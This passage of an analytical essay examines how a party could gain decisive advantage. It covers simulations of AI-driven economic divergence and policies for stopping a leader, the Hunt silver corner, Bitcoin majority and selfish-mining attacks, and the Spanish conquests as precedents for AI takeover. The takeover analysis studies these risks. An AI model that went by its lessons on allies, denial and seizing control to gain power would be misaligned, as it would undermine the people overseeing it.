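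The runs with a hundredfold gap had very different causes:

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology ($\lambda_x>0$) | 1,942 |
| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 |
| Deployment alone | 2 |

Deployment alone rarely produced a lasting lead because hardware was limited. By a rough calculation from the sampled ranges, the links between deployment and technology were strong enough ($\beta\rho>ab$) in about 86% of draws in which the technology gap would shrink by itself. In almost all of those runs, deployment soon outgrew the available hardware, and the outcome then depended on reinvestment.

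The runs with self-reinforcing technology also reached the hundredfold gap sooner, in a median of about 10 years compared with about 14.5 for the others. Some took as little as three years.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The range for $\lambda_x$ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of draws. A positive $\lambda_x$ always makes the gaps grow, so Sytsma's choice of range guaranteed that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would diverge. It would therefore be a mistake to read these results as a 50% chance that someone gets a hundred times richer than everyone else.

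The outcome was uncertain only in the other 1,500 or so runs. A little over half of these converged, and 82, or about 5.5%, reached a hundredfold gap. With self-reinforcing technology, about 78% of runs reached that gap. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance and accepted the rest of the model would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs.

The top of the range is also partly guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a continuous rate of about 1.4 a year and assumes that automating research would make this four times as fast, an increase of 4.2. Half of software progress is then assumed to matter for the economy, and a quarter of the speed-up to survive copying by the follower. This gives

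$$0.5\times0.25\times4.2\approx0.53,$$

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up survived copying, the top of the range would be about 0.21.

The best available evidence suggests that $\lambda_x$ is still negative but rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%. Below 15%, a developer's growth slows as it advances unless it adds researchers or computing power, so a follower with the same inputs tends to catch up even without copying. Even above 15%, the leader's technology gap would widen only if the feedback were stronger than diffusion.

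Self-reinforcing research might also run short of chips, which the RAND model doesn't account for. Sytsma gives hardware no direct effect on technology, so a leader's research can keep accelerating with hardly any hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conflicting estimates of whether that is realistic. In the first, extra research labour can easily make up for a lack of computing power. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, extra labour is almost useless without more computing power. If the second is right, a technological lead would depend much more on hardware than it does in the RAND model.

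### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene when the gap first reached fivefold. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction. The other, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

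| Policy | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a reinvestment loop because the loop depends on hardware, reinvestment and what the leader learns from deployment, and denial reduces all three. Self-reinforcing technology doesn't depend on any of them.

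But the low success rates against self-reinforcing technology may reflect the size of the simulated policy more than the effectiveness of denial in general. Medium denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.04, so it can make $\lambda_x$ negative only if it started below 0.04, which is true of 8% of the positive range. The corresponding figures for weak and strong denial are 4% and 12%, and all three are close to the success rates in the table. Some of the successes were probably only delays past year 20. A policy that cut $\lambda_x$ by 0.2 would presumably do much better, but no one knows how to carry it out.

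Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This seems right for the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. It is less convincing for the other runs. When both began at the same fivefold gap, strong denial succeeded about three times as often as weak denial, and starting strong denial somewhat earlier made little difference to its success rate.

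In the simulations, denying the leader resources costs the follower nothing, and the leader does not retaliate. A real follower would also need to control something the leader could not replace, as ASML does with its chip-printing machines. America's chip controls differ because the country ahead in AI was denying chips to its rival.

### Alliances and other responses

The model contains no third countries, so the follower cannot form an alliance, buy technology from a neutral supplier or exploit a rivalry between leaders. This omission could matter in either direction, judging by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's older model of two hostile countries, which Smith (2020) reviews in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. In Richardson's equations, each country builds more arms in response to the other's, and fewer as the burden of its own increases. The condition for a runaway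 arms race has the same form as $\beta\rho>ab$, with the countries' reactions to each other on the left and their burdens on the right.

Smith notes that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if it would be stable between any two of them. Suppose the burden of arming restrains each country with a strength of 1, and its reaction to each rival drives it to arm with a strength of 0.6. The burden outweighs the reaction to one rival, but the combined reaction to two is 1.2, so all three countries keep arming. Results for two blocs therefore may not hold for three, although an alliance of followers could also weaken a leader's position.

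Richardson's equations also fitted military spending poorly, because the parameters rarely stayed constant. India and Pakistan were a better fit than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The RAND simulations keep every parameter fixed for 20 years unless the follower intervenes.

In reality, catching up might get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that an AI capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it. According to the earlier RAND study, if a larger gap led to faster catching up, a gap that grows without limit in the simulations might instead level off at a very large size.

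The links between technology and deployment may also be weaker than Sytsma's ranges suggest. In *Who’ll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) interviews the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who points out that people can easily switch between ChatGPT and Claude, whereas they had to use Facebook if their friends did. Furman also expects most users to be satisfied with a model well short of the best. Both points imply a low $\rho$, because better technology would not bring the leader many more users. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and espionage, where the second-best model may be useless.

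A weaker party may respond by competing in a different way. Smith cites Brito and Intriligator's argument that increasing returns in one military technology encourage the weaker side to choose another, such as terrorism. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published by CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn argues that countermeasures and bottlenecks outside AI will limit how often an AI lead is decisive.

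### The assumption that AI can replace all labour

In the main model, AI can do everything people can, so a bloc can expand its workforce by running more AI. Sytsma also considers imperfect replacement and argues that it would not rule out a decisive economic advantage. If AI did nine times as much work as people, 1% more AI labour would add 0.9% to the effective workforce under perfect replacement. It would add 0.75% if the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of labour can replace the other, were 2, which would slow the leader but not stop it.

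That argument depends on AI being able to replace human workers fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, some human work is essential, and the number of people caps the effective workforce however much AI a bloc runs. A gap in AI deployment could then widen the income gap only by a limited amount.

Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. The leader in the model is a country or alliance that controls its AI, so the results apply to an AI pursuing its own goals only if that AI already controls something like an economy.

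### Accumulating without better technology

The 80 runs driven by reinvestment also depended on technology, so they do not show that a party can win just by accumulating money and chips. If using more AI did nothing to improve it, $\beta$ would be zero and the condition $\beta\mu>a(c-\mu)$ would require $\mu$ to be greater than $c$. A lead in hardware alone therefore always fades in the sampled ranges, where $\mu$ is at most 0.10 and $c$ is at least 0.10.

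This supports the open-to-all argument in the case it fits best, where two blocs have the same technology and reinvest the same fraction of their income. Nothing in the model then makes the richer bloc pull away. It pulls away only if it learns something from its extra resources that the poorer one does not learn as fast. In that case, a strategy that needs little prediction can give the richer bloc a lasting advantage over a follower using the same strategy.

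The same feedback works against a party that starts small. In the earlier example, with both links at 0.3, a party eventually pulls ahead if its $x+z$ is positive. Suppose a newcomer has technology twice as good as everyone else's but deploys a thousandth as much AI. Its technology gap is 0.69 and its deployment gap is −6.91, so $x+z$ is negative. The newcomer falls further behind in deployment and loses its technological lead within about four months. Linear equations are unreliable for gaps this large, but the direction makes sense, since whoever runs the most AI also learns the most from it. Such a newcomer would need some way to gain resources other than outgrowing its rivals.

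## Silver and Bitcoin: how large a share gives control

A newcomer that cannot outgrow its rivals might try to buy up a resource they need. In the 1970s two Texan brothers, Bunker and Herbert Hunt, tried to do this with silver. Nobody knew in advance how much silver they would need to dictate its price, and the exchanges where they traded changed the rules before anyone found out. Bitcoin, a digital currency, has a known threshold by design, because anyone with more than half of the computing power that maintains its records can rewrite the recent ones.

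### How much silver the Hunts held

The Hunt brothers came from a family with an oil fortune. *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that in the early 1970s they decided silver was too cheap at about $2 an ounce. They eventually accumulated about 50 million ounces, and the price rose as high as $6.70. It then fell when Mexico sold 55 million ounces, more than the brothers owned.

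Their largest purchases began in the summer of 1979. Between 31 July and 1 January 1980, the brothers and IMIC, a company the family had formed with two Saudi investors, increased their silver holdings from 123 million ounces to 195 million. About half of this was bullion, and the rest was futures contracts, which are agreements to buy silver at a fixed price on a later date.

How large a share this was depends on what one counts as the supply.

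| Compared with | Hunt and IMIC position |
|---|---|
| Estimated world silver stocks (1.3 billion ounces) | 15% |
| Reported US stocks (340 million ounces) | 57% |
| US industrial consumption in 1979 | 121% |
| Open silver contracts on the two US futures exchanges (futures only) | 9% |

A buyer of futures can insist on delivery, and the seller must then provide silver that is already in a warehouse licensed by the exchange. The pressure the Hunts could put on the people who had sold them futures therefore depended on how much of that silver they controlled, which the figures above don't show. *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010) reports that at the end of December 1979, the Hunts and a second set of investors, known as the Conti group, owned more than half of the silver in the licensed warehouses of Comex, the main silver exchange. They also held contracts for March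 delivery equal to 122% of all the silver there.

If both groups had insisted on delivery, the sellers would have had to bring in silver from elsewhere or pay the buyers to cancel. Plenty of silver existed, but much of it was in the wrong place or form. Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture* reports that the charge for refining an ounce rose from $0.10 to $4.00. A holder with 15% of the world's silver could therefore have had a decisive share of the silver available for delivery in March, at least until more arrived.

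The rising price put pressure on sellers such as Phibro, a metals dealer that had sold about 12,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in the value of its own silver. Phibro had to pay cash to cover its losses on those contracts, even though its silver was now worth more. It feared that a further rise could cost it another $3 billion, which it did not have.

### Why market value overstated their position

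Large purchases raise the price of whatever the buyer wants. IMIC bought about 500 contracts, or 2.5 million ounces, on most trading days from late July to early September. Silver for September delivery rose from $9.54 an ounce on 22 August to $15.90 on 18 September.

The Hunts were not the only buyers, and their part in the price rise is disputed. Their lawyers attributed it to world events, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the revolution in Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunts Deny Manipulating Silver Prices*. The House Agriculture Committee, in its report on the *Futures Trading Act of 1982*, thought it reasonable to suppose that the Hunts and the Conti group had contributed substantially to the rise, but could not say how much or whether they had worked together. In a civil case tried in 1988, a jury found that the Hunts and others had manipulated the market.

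Such buying distorts the value of a holding. Suppose a party buys 40 units of something whose price starts at 100 and rises 2% with each purchase. It pays 6,161 in total. The last unit costs about 221, so at the market price the 40 units are worth 8,832, an apparent profit of 43%. But if each sale pushes the price back down the same path, the party can get no more than 6,161 for them. Its own buying created the whole apparent profit, and the next unit would cost even more.

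The SEC's staff valued the Hunts' silver at $6.6 billion at the end of 1979, assuming they could have sold that much at or near the quoted price. Selling so much could have lowered the price, the same problem that led Renaissance to limit the size of Medallion. The Hunts, however, could turn part of their paper profit into cash without selling anything. Futures exchanges settle gains and losses daily, so each $1 rise in the price brought the brothers and IMIC about $97 million. By the end of the year, the two brothers had received about $1.4 billion this way.

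They had also put up little of their own money, since a $30,000 deposit was enough to control a contract for more than $170,000 of silver. While the price rose, the position generated cash they could use to enlarge it. This was a form of increasing returns, but the same arrangement would drain their cash if the price fell.

### How other participants responded

The Hunts' rivals did not need to copy them, because high prices reduced industrial demand and brought more silver onto the market, much as Mexico's sale had done when it ended the first rise. The exchanges also changed the rules, in consultation with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator.

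Comex had already raised the deposits it required. On 7 January 1980 it limited speculators to 2,000 contracts each, with no more than 500 in the nearest month. The brothers and IMIC together held nearly 20,000 contracts across the two exchanges. On 21 January Comex banned all trades except those that closed existing positions or hedged a commercial risk, and the Chicago Board of Trade did the same for the nearest months a day later. The price had peaked above $50 on 17 January, and on the 22nd it fell by about $10 to $34. Comex then told brokers to count the family's accounts together, and from 4 February the deposit on positions as large as theirs doubled to $60,000 per contract at some firms.

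Herbert Hunt later asked Congress to investigate whether members of the exchanges' boards had acted to protect their own money, since some had sold futures and stood to gain if the price fell. The *Futures Trading Act of 1982* report found no proof of this. Most of the board members' futures positions were hedges, and Comex's board members as a group owned more silver than they had sold. But a lower price relieved some of them of heavy borrowing costs. The motive made little difference to the Hunts, because other people controlled the exchanges where they had built their position and could decide that it was too large.

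The Hunts now lost cash every day as the price fell. Between 17 January and 27 March they increased their silver-related borrowing by about $896 million, but lenders became harder to find. Barclays turned them down in early March, partly because selling so much collateral might push its value below the amount of the loan.

The price of silver fell from $29.75 on 10 March to $10.80 on 27 March. By 26 March the Hunts had stopped paying their brokers, who then sold most of the Hunts' futures and some of their bullion. Exchange rules allowed contracts for later months to fall by only $1 a day, so on 27 March their quoted prices averaged about $13 more than anyone would pay. The next day, IMIC's account at the broker Merrill Lynch had a surplus of $64 million at quoted futures prices, but a shortfall of $83 million at the price of silver for immediate delivery.

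The brothers and IMIC owed $1.75 billion, not counting their futures debts, and relied on a $1.1 billion loan through the family's oil company to settle what they owed. In 1989 Bunker Hunt agreed to a $10 million penalty and a ban on commodity trading (*$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

The House committee estimated that on 2 April the Hunt group still owned about 150 million ounces of bullion. That was about 12% of the world's silver, and considerably more bullion than the brothers and IMIC had held at the start of the year. But they had lost the contracts, credit and trading rights that had made their silver a threat to sellers. Most of the fall in price came before their brokers liquidated their positions. The House committee thought the expectation of such sales had made the fall worse, so a large holding can lose value before its owner sells any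 of it.

### Why half is decisive in Bitcoin

A network of miners, rather than a bank, keeps Bitcoin's records. Users send their payments to the miners, who collect them into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle for each block by trial and error. The first to find a solution adds its block to a public chain and earns new coins. The network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that this happens about once every ten minutes. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power.

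Ordinary mining therefore fits the open-to-all argument almost perfectly. Someone with 10% of the computing power earns about 10% of the coins, and no forecast improves the odds. If all miners double their machines, the puzzle gets harder and everyone's share stays the same.

When two miners extend the chain in different ways, everyone is supposed to follow the longer branch, and payments recorded only in the shorter one no longer count. An attacker can use this rule to steal from a merchant by paying for goods and, while waiting for them to arrive, secretly working on a branch that leaves the payment out. If the secret branch becomes the longer one, the attacker publishes it after receiving the goods and gets the money back.

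Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, calculated the chance of catching up. Suppose the attacker has a fraction $q$ of the computing power and is one block behind. Let $a$ be the chance of ever drawing level. The attacker finds the next block with probability $q$ and is then level. Otherwise it falls two behind and has to make up one block twice, which has probability $a^2$. So

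$$a=q+(1-q)a^2,$$

which has the solutions $a=1$ and $a=q/(1-q)$. If $q$ is below one half, the second solution applies. An attacker who is $z$ blocks behind has to make up a block $z$ times, so the chance of ever catching up is

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^z.$$

If $q$ is one half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

| Attacker's share of computing power | Catches up from 6 blocks behind | Catches up from 60 blocks behind |
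|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | Less than one in a billion |
| 40% | 8.8% | Less than one in a billion |
| 45% | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 49% | 79% | 9% |
| 50% or more | Certain | Certain |

A merchant who waits for six blocks before handing over the goods runs a larger risk than the middle column shows, because the attacker will usually have found some blocks during the wait. An attacker with 30% of the computing power has about a 16% chance of catching up. The merchant can reduce the risk by waiting longer, but only if the attacker has less than half of the computing power.

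Even with a bare majority of the computing power, an attacker catches up slowly. With 51%, the attacker gains an average of one block on the rest of the network for every 50 found. At the usual pace, catching up from six blocks behind takes about two days, and from 60 behind about three weeks. With 60% of the computing power, catching up from six behind takes about five hours. Other people therefore have some time to notice and respond if the attacker's share is just above one half.

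A miner with a lasting majority could ignore every block it did not find. It would then collect all the new coins, even with only 51% of the machines, and could refuse to record any payment it chose. It could not spend other people's coins, because that requires their private keys. Davidson's condition for a trading bloc to outgrow everyone else is also a share of half, although that process is much slower.

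### Earning more than a proportional share

A miner may be able to get ahead with much less than half the mining power. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes a strategy called selfish mining, in which a pool (a group of miners who work together and divide the rewards) hides its new blocks for a while, so the other miners keep working on an outdated branch.

Suppose the pool finds two blocks in a row and publishes neither. When the others find one, the pool releases both of its own. Its branch is longer, so everyone adopts it, and the others' block earns nothing. The risk comes when the pool has only one secret block and someone else finds a competing one. The pool publishes at once, and the two branches are tied. Let $\gamma$ be the fraction of the other miners' computing power that works on the pool's branch during a tie. Selfish mining then earns the pool more than its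 share $\alpha$ of the computing power if

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}<\alpha<\frac12.$$

The lower limit is one third if the pool's block always reaches other miners too late, and one quarter if half of them build on it. If all of them do, a pool of any size gains. The following figures, calculated with Eyal and Sirer's formula, are the percentages of rewards a selfish pool would receive.

| Pool's share of computing power | No others on its branch in a tie | Half on its branch | All on its branch |
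|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| 45% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 70.9% |

Above the threshold, mining has increasing returns, so a larger pool earns more per machine. In the middle column, a pool with 30% of the computing power earns about 9% more per machine than it would by following the rules, and one with 40% earns about 31% more. Eyal and Sirer expected other miners to join such a pool for the extra income until it had a majority. They argued that a pool could bring the threshold close to zero by placing many dummy computers around the network to spread its blocks faster. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would set the threshold at one quarter.

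That collapse had not happened by 2015. Some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power in 2013, and at times more than a third. But *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015) reported that nobody had yet observed selfish mining in Bitcoin, and suggested that this was partly because it requires a large, well-connected pool. It also found that Eyal and Sirer's strategy is not the best one, so a pool that can't profit from it may still profit by breaking the rules in another way.

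Delay also deters selfish mining, which wastes some of the pool's own blocks as well as other people's. The pool therefore earns less until the network makes the puzzle easier, and Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty only about every two weeks. Miners also own coins and specialised machines that would lose value if people stopped trusting the currency. Eyal and Sirer conjectured that few miners would stay honest out of concern for the system, but owning these assets gives miners a financial reason to protect it.

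### Two pools near half

The mining pool GHash.io came closest to holding a majority of Bitcoin's computing power. Its share passed 40% in January 2014, and its operator promised to avoid reaching 51%. By some counts it briefly passed half in June, though reports disagreed about how long this lasted. These counts are imprecise because observers estimate a pool's share from the blocks it finds. Bitcoin adds about 144 blocks a day, so a pool with 45% of the computing power would by luck find more than half of them on about one day in ten.

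GHash.io is not known to have used its position that June to reverse payments. After public criticism, the mining company BitFury moved some of its machines out of the pool, and in July the operator promised to stay below 40%. Members can usually switch pools within minutes, so an operator controls a large share only while they choose to stay.

In August 2025 Qubic, a separate blockchain network, announced that it had carried out a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed to keep payments private. It had attracted miners by selling the Monero they earned and using the proceeds to pay them bonuses and support the price of its own token. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, dispute the claim. They attributed about 13,800 blocks to Qubic between August and mid-October, partly using keys Qubic later released, and estimated that it had 23% of Monero's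 computing power on average. Its share passed half in a few individual hours, but never over a whole day or week.

Finding at least half of the blocks in a single hour is weak evidence that a mining pool has most of the computing power. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour, so a pool with 35% of the computing power would find at least half of them in about one hour out of fifteen.

Qubic withheld blocks, which wasted more of other miners' blocks and caused longer stretches of the chain to be replaced. But the strategy earned less than honest mining would have. Over ten periods of apparent selfish mining and the gaps after them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, while honest mining with the same computing power would have earned about 11,505, or 4% more.

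Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts a loss here. Lee and Kim estimate that Qubic had 28% of the computing power during the ten periods. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so almost none of them worked on its branch in a tie. That made the threshold one third. Qubic's estimated share was above a third in five of the periods, but it earned more than its share of the blocks in only two of those. It also made mistakes, such as mining two competing blocks at the same point in the chain.

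Monero's supporters acted before they knew whether Qubic would reach a majority, connecting to its network, reconstructing some of its secret blocks and trying to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages, and it changed the encryption method several times after observers broke the first one. It later left transactions out of the data it shared, so nobody else could assemble a complete block in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publication affected Qubic's earnings.

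Qubic may have wanted publicity more than it wanted Monero, but its token's price gives little sign that the publicity worked. Between 1 August and 17 October, Qubic's price fell by 43% and Monero's by 1%. Still, the campaign shows why GHash.io's retreat may be a poor guide to how a determined attacker would behave. Bitcoin miners who left GHash.io were protecting the currency they earned, whereas Qubic paid its miners partly in bonuses that did not depend on Monero's long-term health.

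Even a lasting majority would control Bitcoin's records only as long as other people kept using its version of them. In March 2013 a software fault split Bitcoin's chain in two, and the two largest pools resolved the split by abandoning one branch. Users facing a hostile majority could likewise agree on new rules that rejected its blocks or made its machines useless. Most of them would have to agree quickly, and businesses that had already accepted payments on the rejected branch could lose money.

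## Spanish conquests that began with few resources

Lasting control of Bitcoin's records takes about half of the network's computing power, but Spanish expeditions in the 16th century brought down the two largest empires in the Americas after starting with a far smaller share of the soldiers and wealth around them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better than its opponents'. This is a stronger claim than the one in his 2019 essay, which relied on a large lead in technology.

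### From landing to conquest

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men and a few horses and cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. In August he marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 50 warriors from an allied city and 200 porters, according to a 2007 article in the magazine Military History, republished by HistoryNet. His men had 32 crossbows, 15 matchlock guns and four light cannons.

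On the way they fought Tlaxcala, a confederacy that the Aztecs had surrounded but not conquered. Within days, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. Their porters could have carried only enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. Tlaxcala's ruling council then stopped the attacks and allied with the Spaniards.

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for a time. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, sent about 900 men to arrest him. Cortés defeated them in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. But the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled, and the Spaniards lost hundreds of men while escaping the city. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec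 warriors and took the city on 13 August.

In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa on 16 November 1532 (Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*). Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) puts the odds at 476 to one, which implies an Inca army of about 80,000. Pizarro had promised to come in peace, but he ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and captured the emperor, and the rest of the army withdrew. Eight months later, after receiving a roomful of gold as ransom, Pizarro had Atahualpa executed.

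Pizarro then allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

### Better weapons and more experience

Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' technology was important but not overwhelming. Pizarro had only a dozen guns, and PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* describes his men's steel weapons and armour as far more useful than the guns. In Mexico, Tlaxcalan obsidian blades could behead a horse, and many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for the local quilted cotton. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Restall credits the long steel sword more than guns or horses. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, argues that he underrates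 cavalry, against which the Aztecs and Incas had no effective defence.

Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone does not explain Cortés's success. He imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better. He infers that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience with such conquests. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo calls this explanation a non-expert guess.

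However, the thought experiment doesn't isolate skill. The 500 warriors would also have lacked resistance to European diseases and reinforcements from overseas, so they might have failed for those reasons.

Some statistical evidence suggests that skill can matter more than technology. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles fought since 1600. Better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, and better morale or intelligence by a little over 25 points each. Better technology had no clear effect. But the historians who rated each army's leadership and morale already knew who had won. The armies were also probably more evenly matched in weapons than the Spaniards and the Incas were.

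### Allies who supplied most of the army

Tlaxcala had its own reasons for sparing Cortés. The HistoryNet article estimates that Tlaxcala was perhaps no more than two decades from total defeat by the Aztecs. In Mexican warfare, armies usually won by breaking through the enemy's line, which was hard when both sides had the same weapons. The Tlaxcalans had seen Spanish guns and crossbows break up their own formations. The Spaniards were too few to exploit the gaps they made, but Tlaxcala had enough soldiers to do so. The article concludes that the Spaniards took credit for a Tlaxcalan victory, and that they never made up more than 1% of the forces fighting the Aztecs.

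Restall estimates that 200 Indigenous soldiers fought alongside each Spaniard against the Aztecs, and that this coalition was four to five times as large as the enemy's army, according to Kirkus Reviews. On those figures, the Spaniards made up about 0.4% of all the soldiers in the war, and their coalition at least 80%. Kokotajlo's figures make the two sides more equal. All these numbers are uncertain, because conquistadors exaggerated the odds against them in the hope of rewards from the crown. But on any of these estimates, a few hundred Spaniards did not defeat everyone else in Mexico combined.

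In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months after the essay, Kokotajlo builds his argument on this point. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a leader persuades people to obey. Each victory brings new allies, who help win the next battle, so the leader never has to fight everyone at once. This account fits the events better than one based on Spanish cunning alone.

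It is less clear whether the Spaniards were using their native allies or being used by them. The most notorious massacre of the march to Tenochtitlan took place in Cholula, a city that had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. In Restall's account, as Not Even Past describes it, the Tlaxcalans alone planned the massacre. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires.

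The historians are persuasive about who won the war, but the Spaniards still ended up ruling Mexico. They broke treaties with their allies, although Tlaxcala kept a privileged status. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels and ended up in power instead. He thinks Spanish cunning is only a small part of the answer. One likely reason is that more Spaniards kept arriving while disease killed their allies.

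In Peru, Lakeman (2025) writes in *Conquest of the Incas*, about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled a population of 8 to 10 million, of which they made up only about 1%. By capturing the emperor, Pizarro gained some control over a government that most of its subjects already obeyed, so he did not have to build one.

### Disease, civil war and reinforcements

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage, so it cannot explain how he got that far. It weakened Tenochtitlan before the final siege, but it also killed people on his side, including Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had done most to bring about the alliance with Cortés.

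Peru was in a worse state when Pizarro arrived. An epidemic had struck the empire, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Kokotajlo wrote *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* before he had read much of the history, and in it he expected to find that disease had helped start the war.

Several readers objected that disease explained most of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this after reading three long histories. An epidemic that killed 90% of Atahualpa's soldiers would still have left Pizarro's men outnumbered 48 to one. But the number of deaths may understate the damage, since an epidemic can also kill the people a government depends on.

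His best evidence that a small force can win without an epidemic is the campaign of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He had help from local allies but did not benefit from plague or civil war. However, he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. Afonso's success is therefore weaker evidence that a small force can overthrow a large state.

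Kokotajlo also says the conquests were more or less complete without support from home. The Spanish crown did not send a large army, but later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards in Mexico perhaps eightfold, according to the HistoryNet article, and about half of these men survived. Estimates of Spanish losses in the escape from Tenochtitlan range from 800 to 1,200, more than Cortés brought in 1519. Without the men sent to arrest him and others who came later, he would have had almost no Spaniards left. His initial share of the soldiers in Mexico therefore understates what he could draw on.

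### What rivals could learn and copy

Some of the Spaniards' advantages came from knowing more. They had learned from earlier conquests that capturing a ruler could paralyse a state, and Atahualpa apparently did not expect them to try. SuperSummary quotes Restall's view that neither Cortés nor Pizarro made original decisions. Adam Herring, an art historian at SMU, told the university that the Incas were overconfident and did not understand how destructive horses and metal weapons could be.

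In other ways, the Spaniards knew less than the people they met. Cortés had misjudged the strength of the Maya, the Aztecs and his first allies, and he started the war with Tlaxcala by attacking a scouting party. The Tlaxcalans were the ones who saw how his weapons could defeat the Aztecs. Kokotajlo stresses that Cortés set out knowing very little about Mexico and learned as he went. In this respect the conquest resembles a prediction-light strategy, because Cortés gathered allies and used opportunities as they arose, without an accurate forecast of the war.

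The Spaniards also had horses, steel, ocean-going ships and resistance to smallpox, which a ruler could not have acquired in two years even if he fully understood them. People did try to copy what they could. Dyck reports from one of the books, a history by Alan Covey, that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But by then the Spaniards had already killed the emperor and taken the capital.

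The Spaniards' main competitors in following this strategy were other Spaniards, who had the same weapons and much the same experience. Their results were still unequal, because only one expedition could be first to capture an emperor. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that Cortés attacked before he was strong enough to be sure of winning because another European might have conquered the Aztecs if he had waited. An open strategy can therefore produce a very unequal result when the first to act wins the prize, although it also encourages bad risks.

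### The expeditions that failed

When someone asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to 12 parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If these were the only failures, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes out of eight to 14 attempts, or 14% to 25%. His count was a guess from memory, and some expeditions failed for reasons other than starvation. Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521, but the Calusa attacked it and he died of a wound. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

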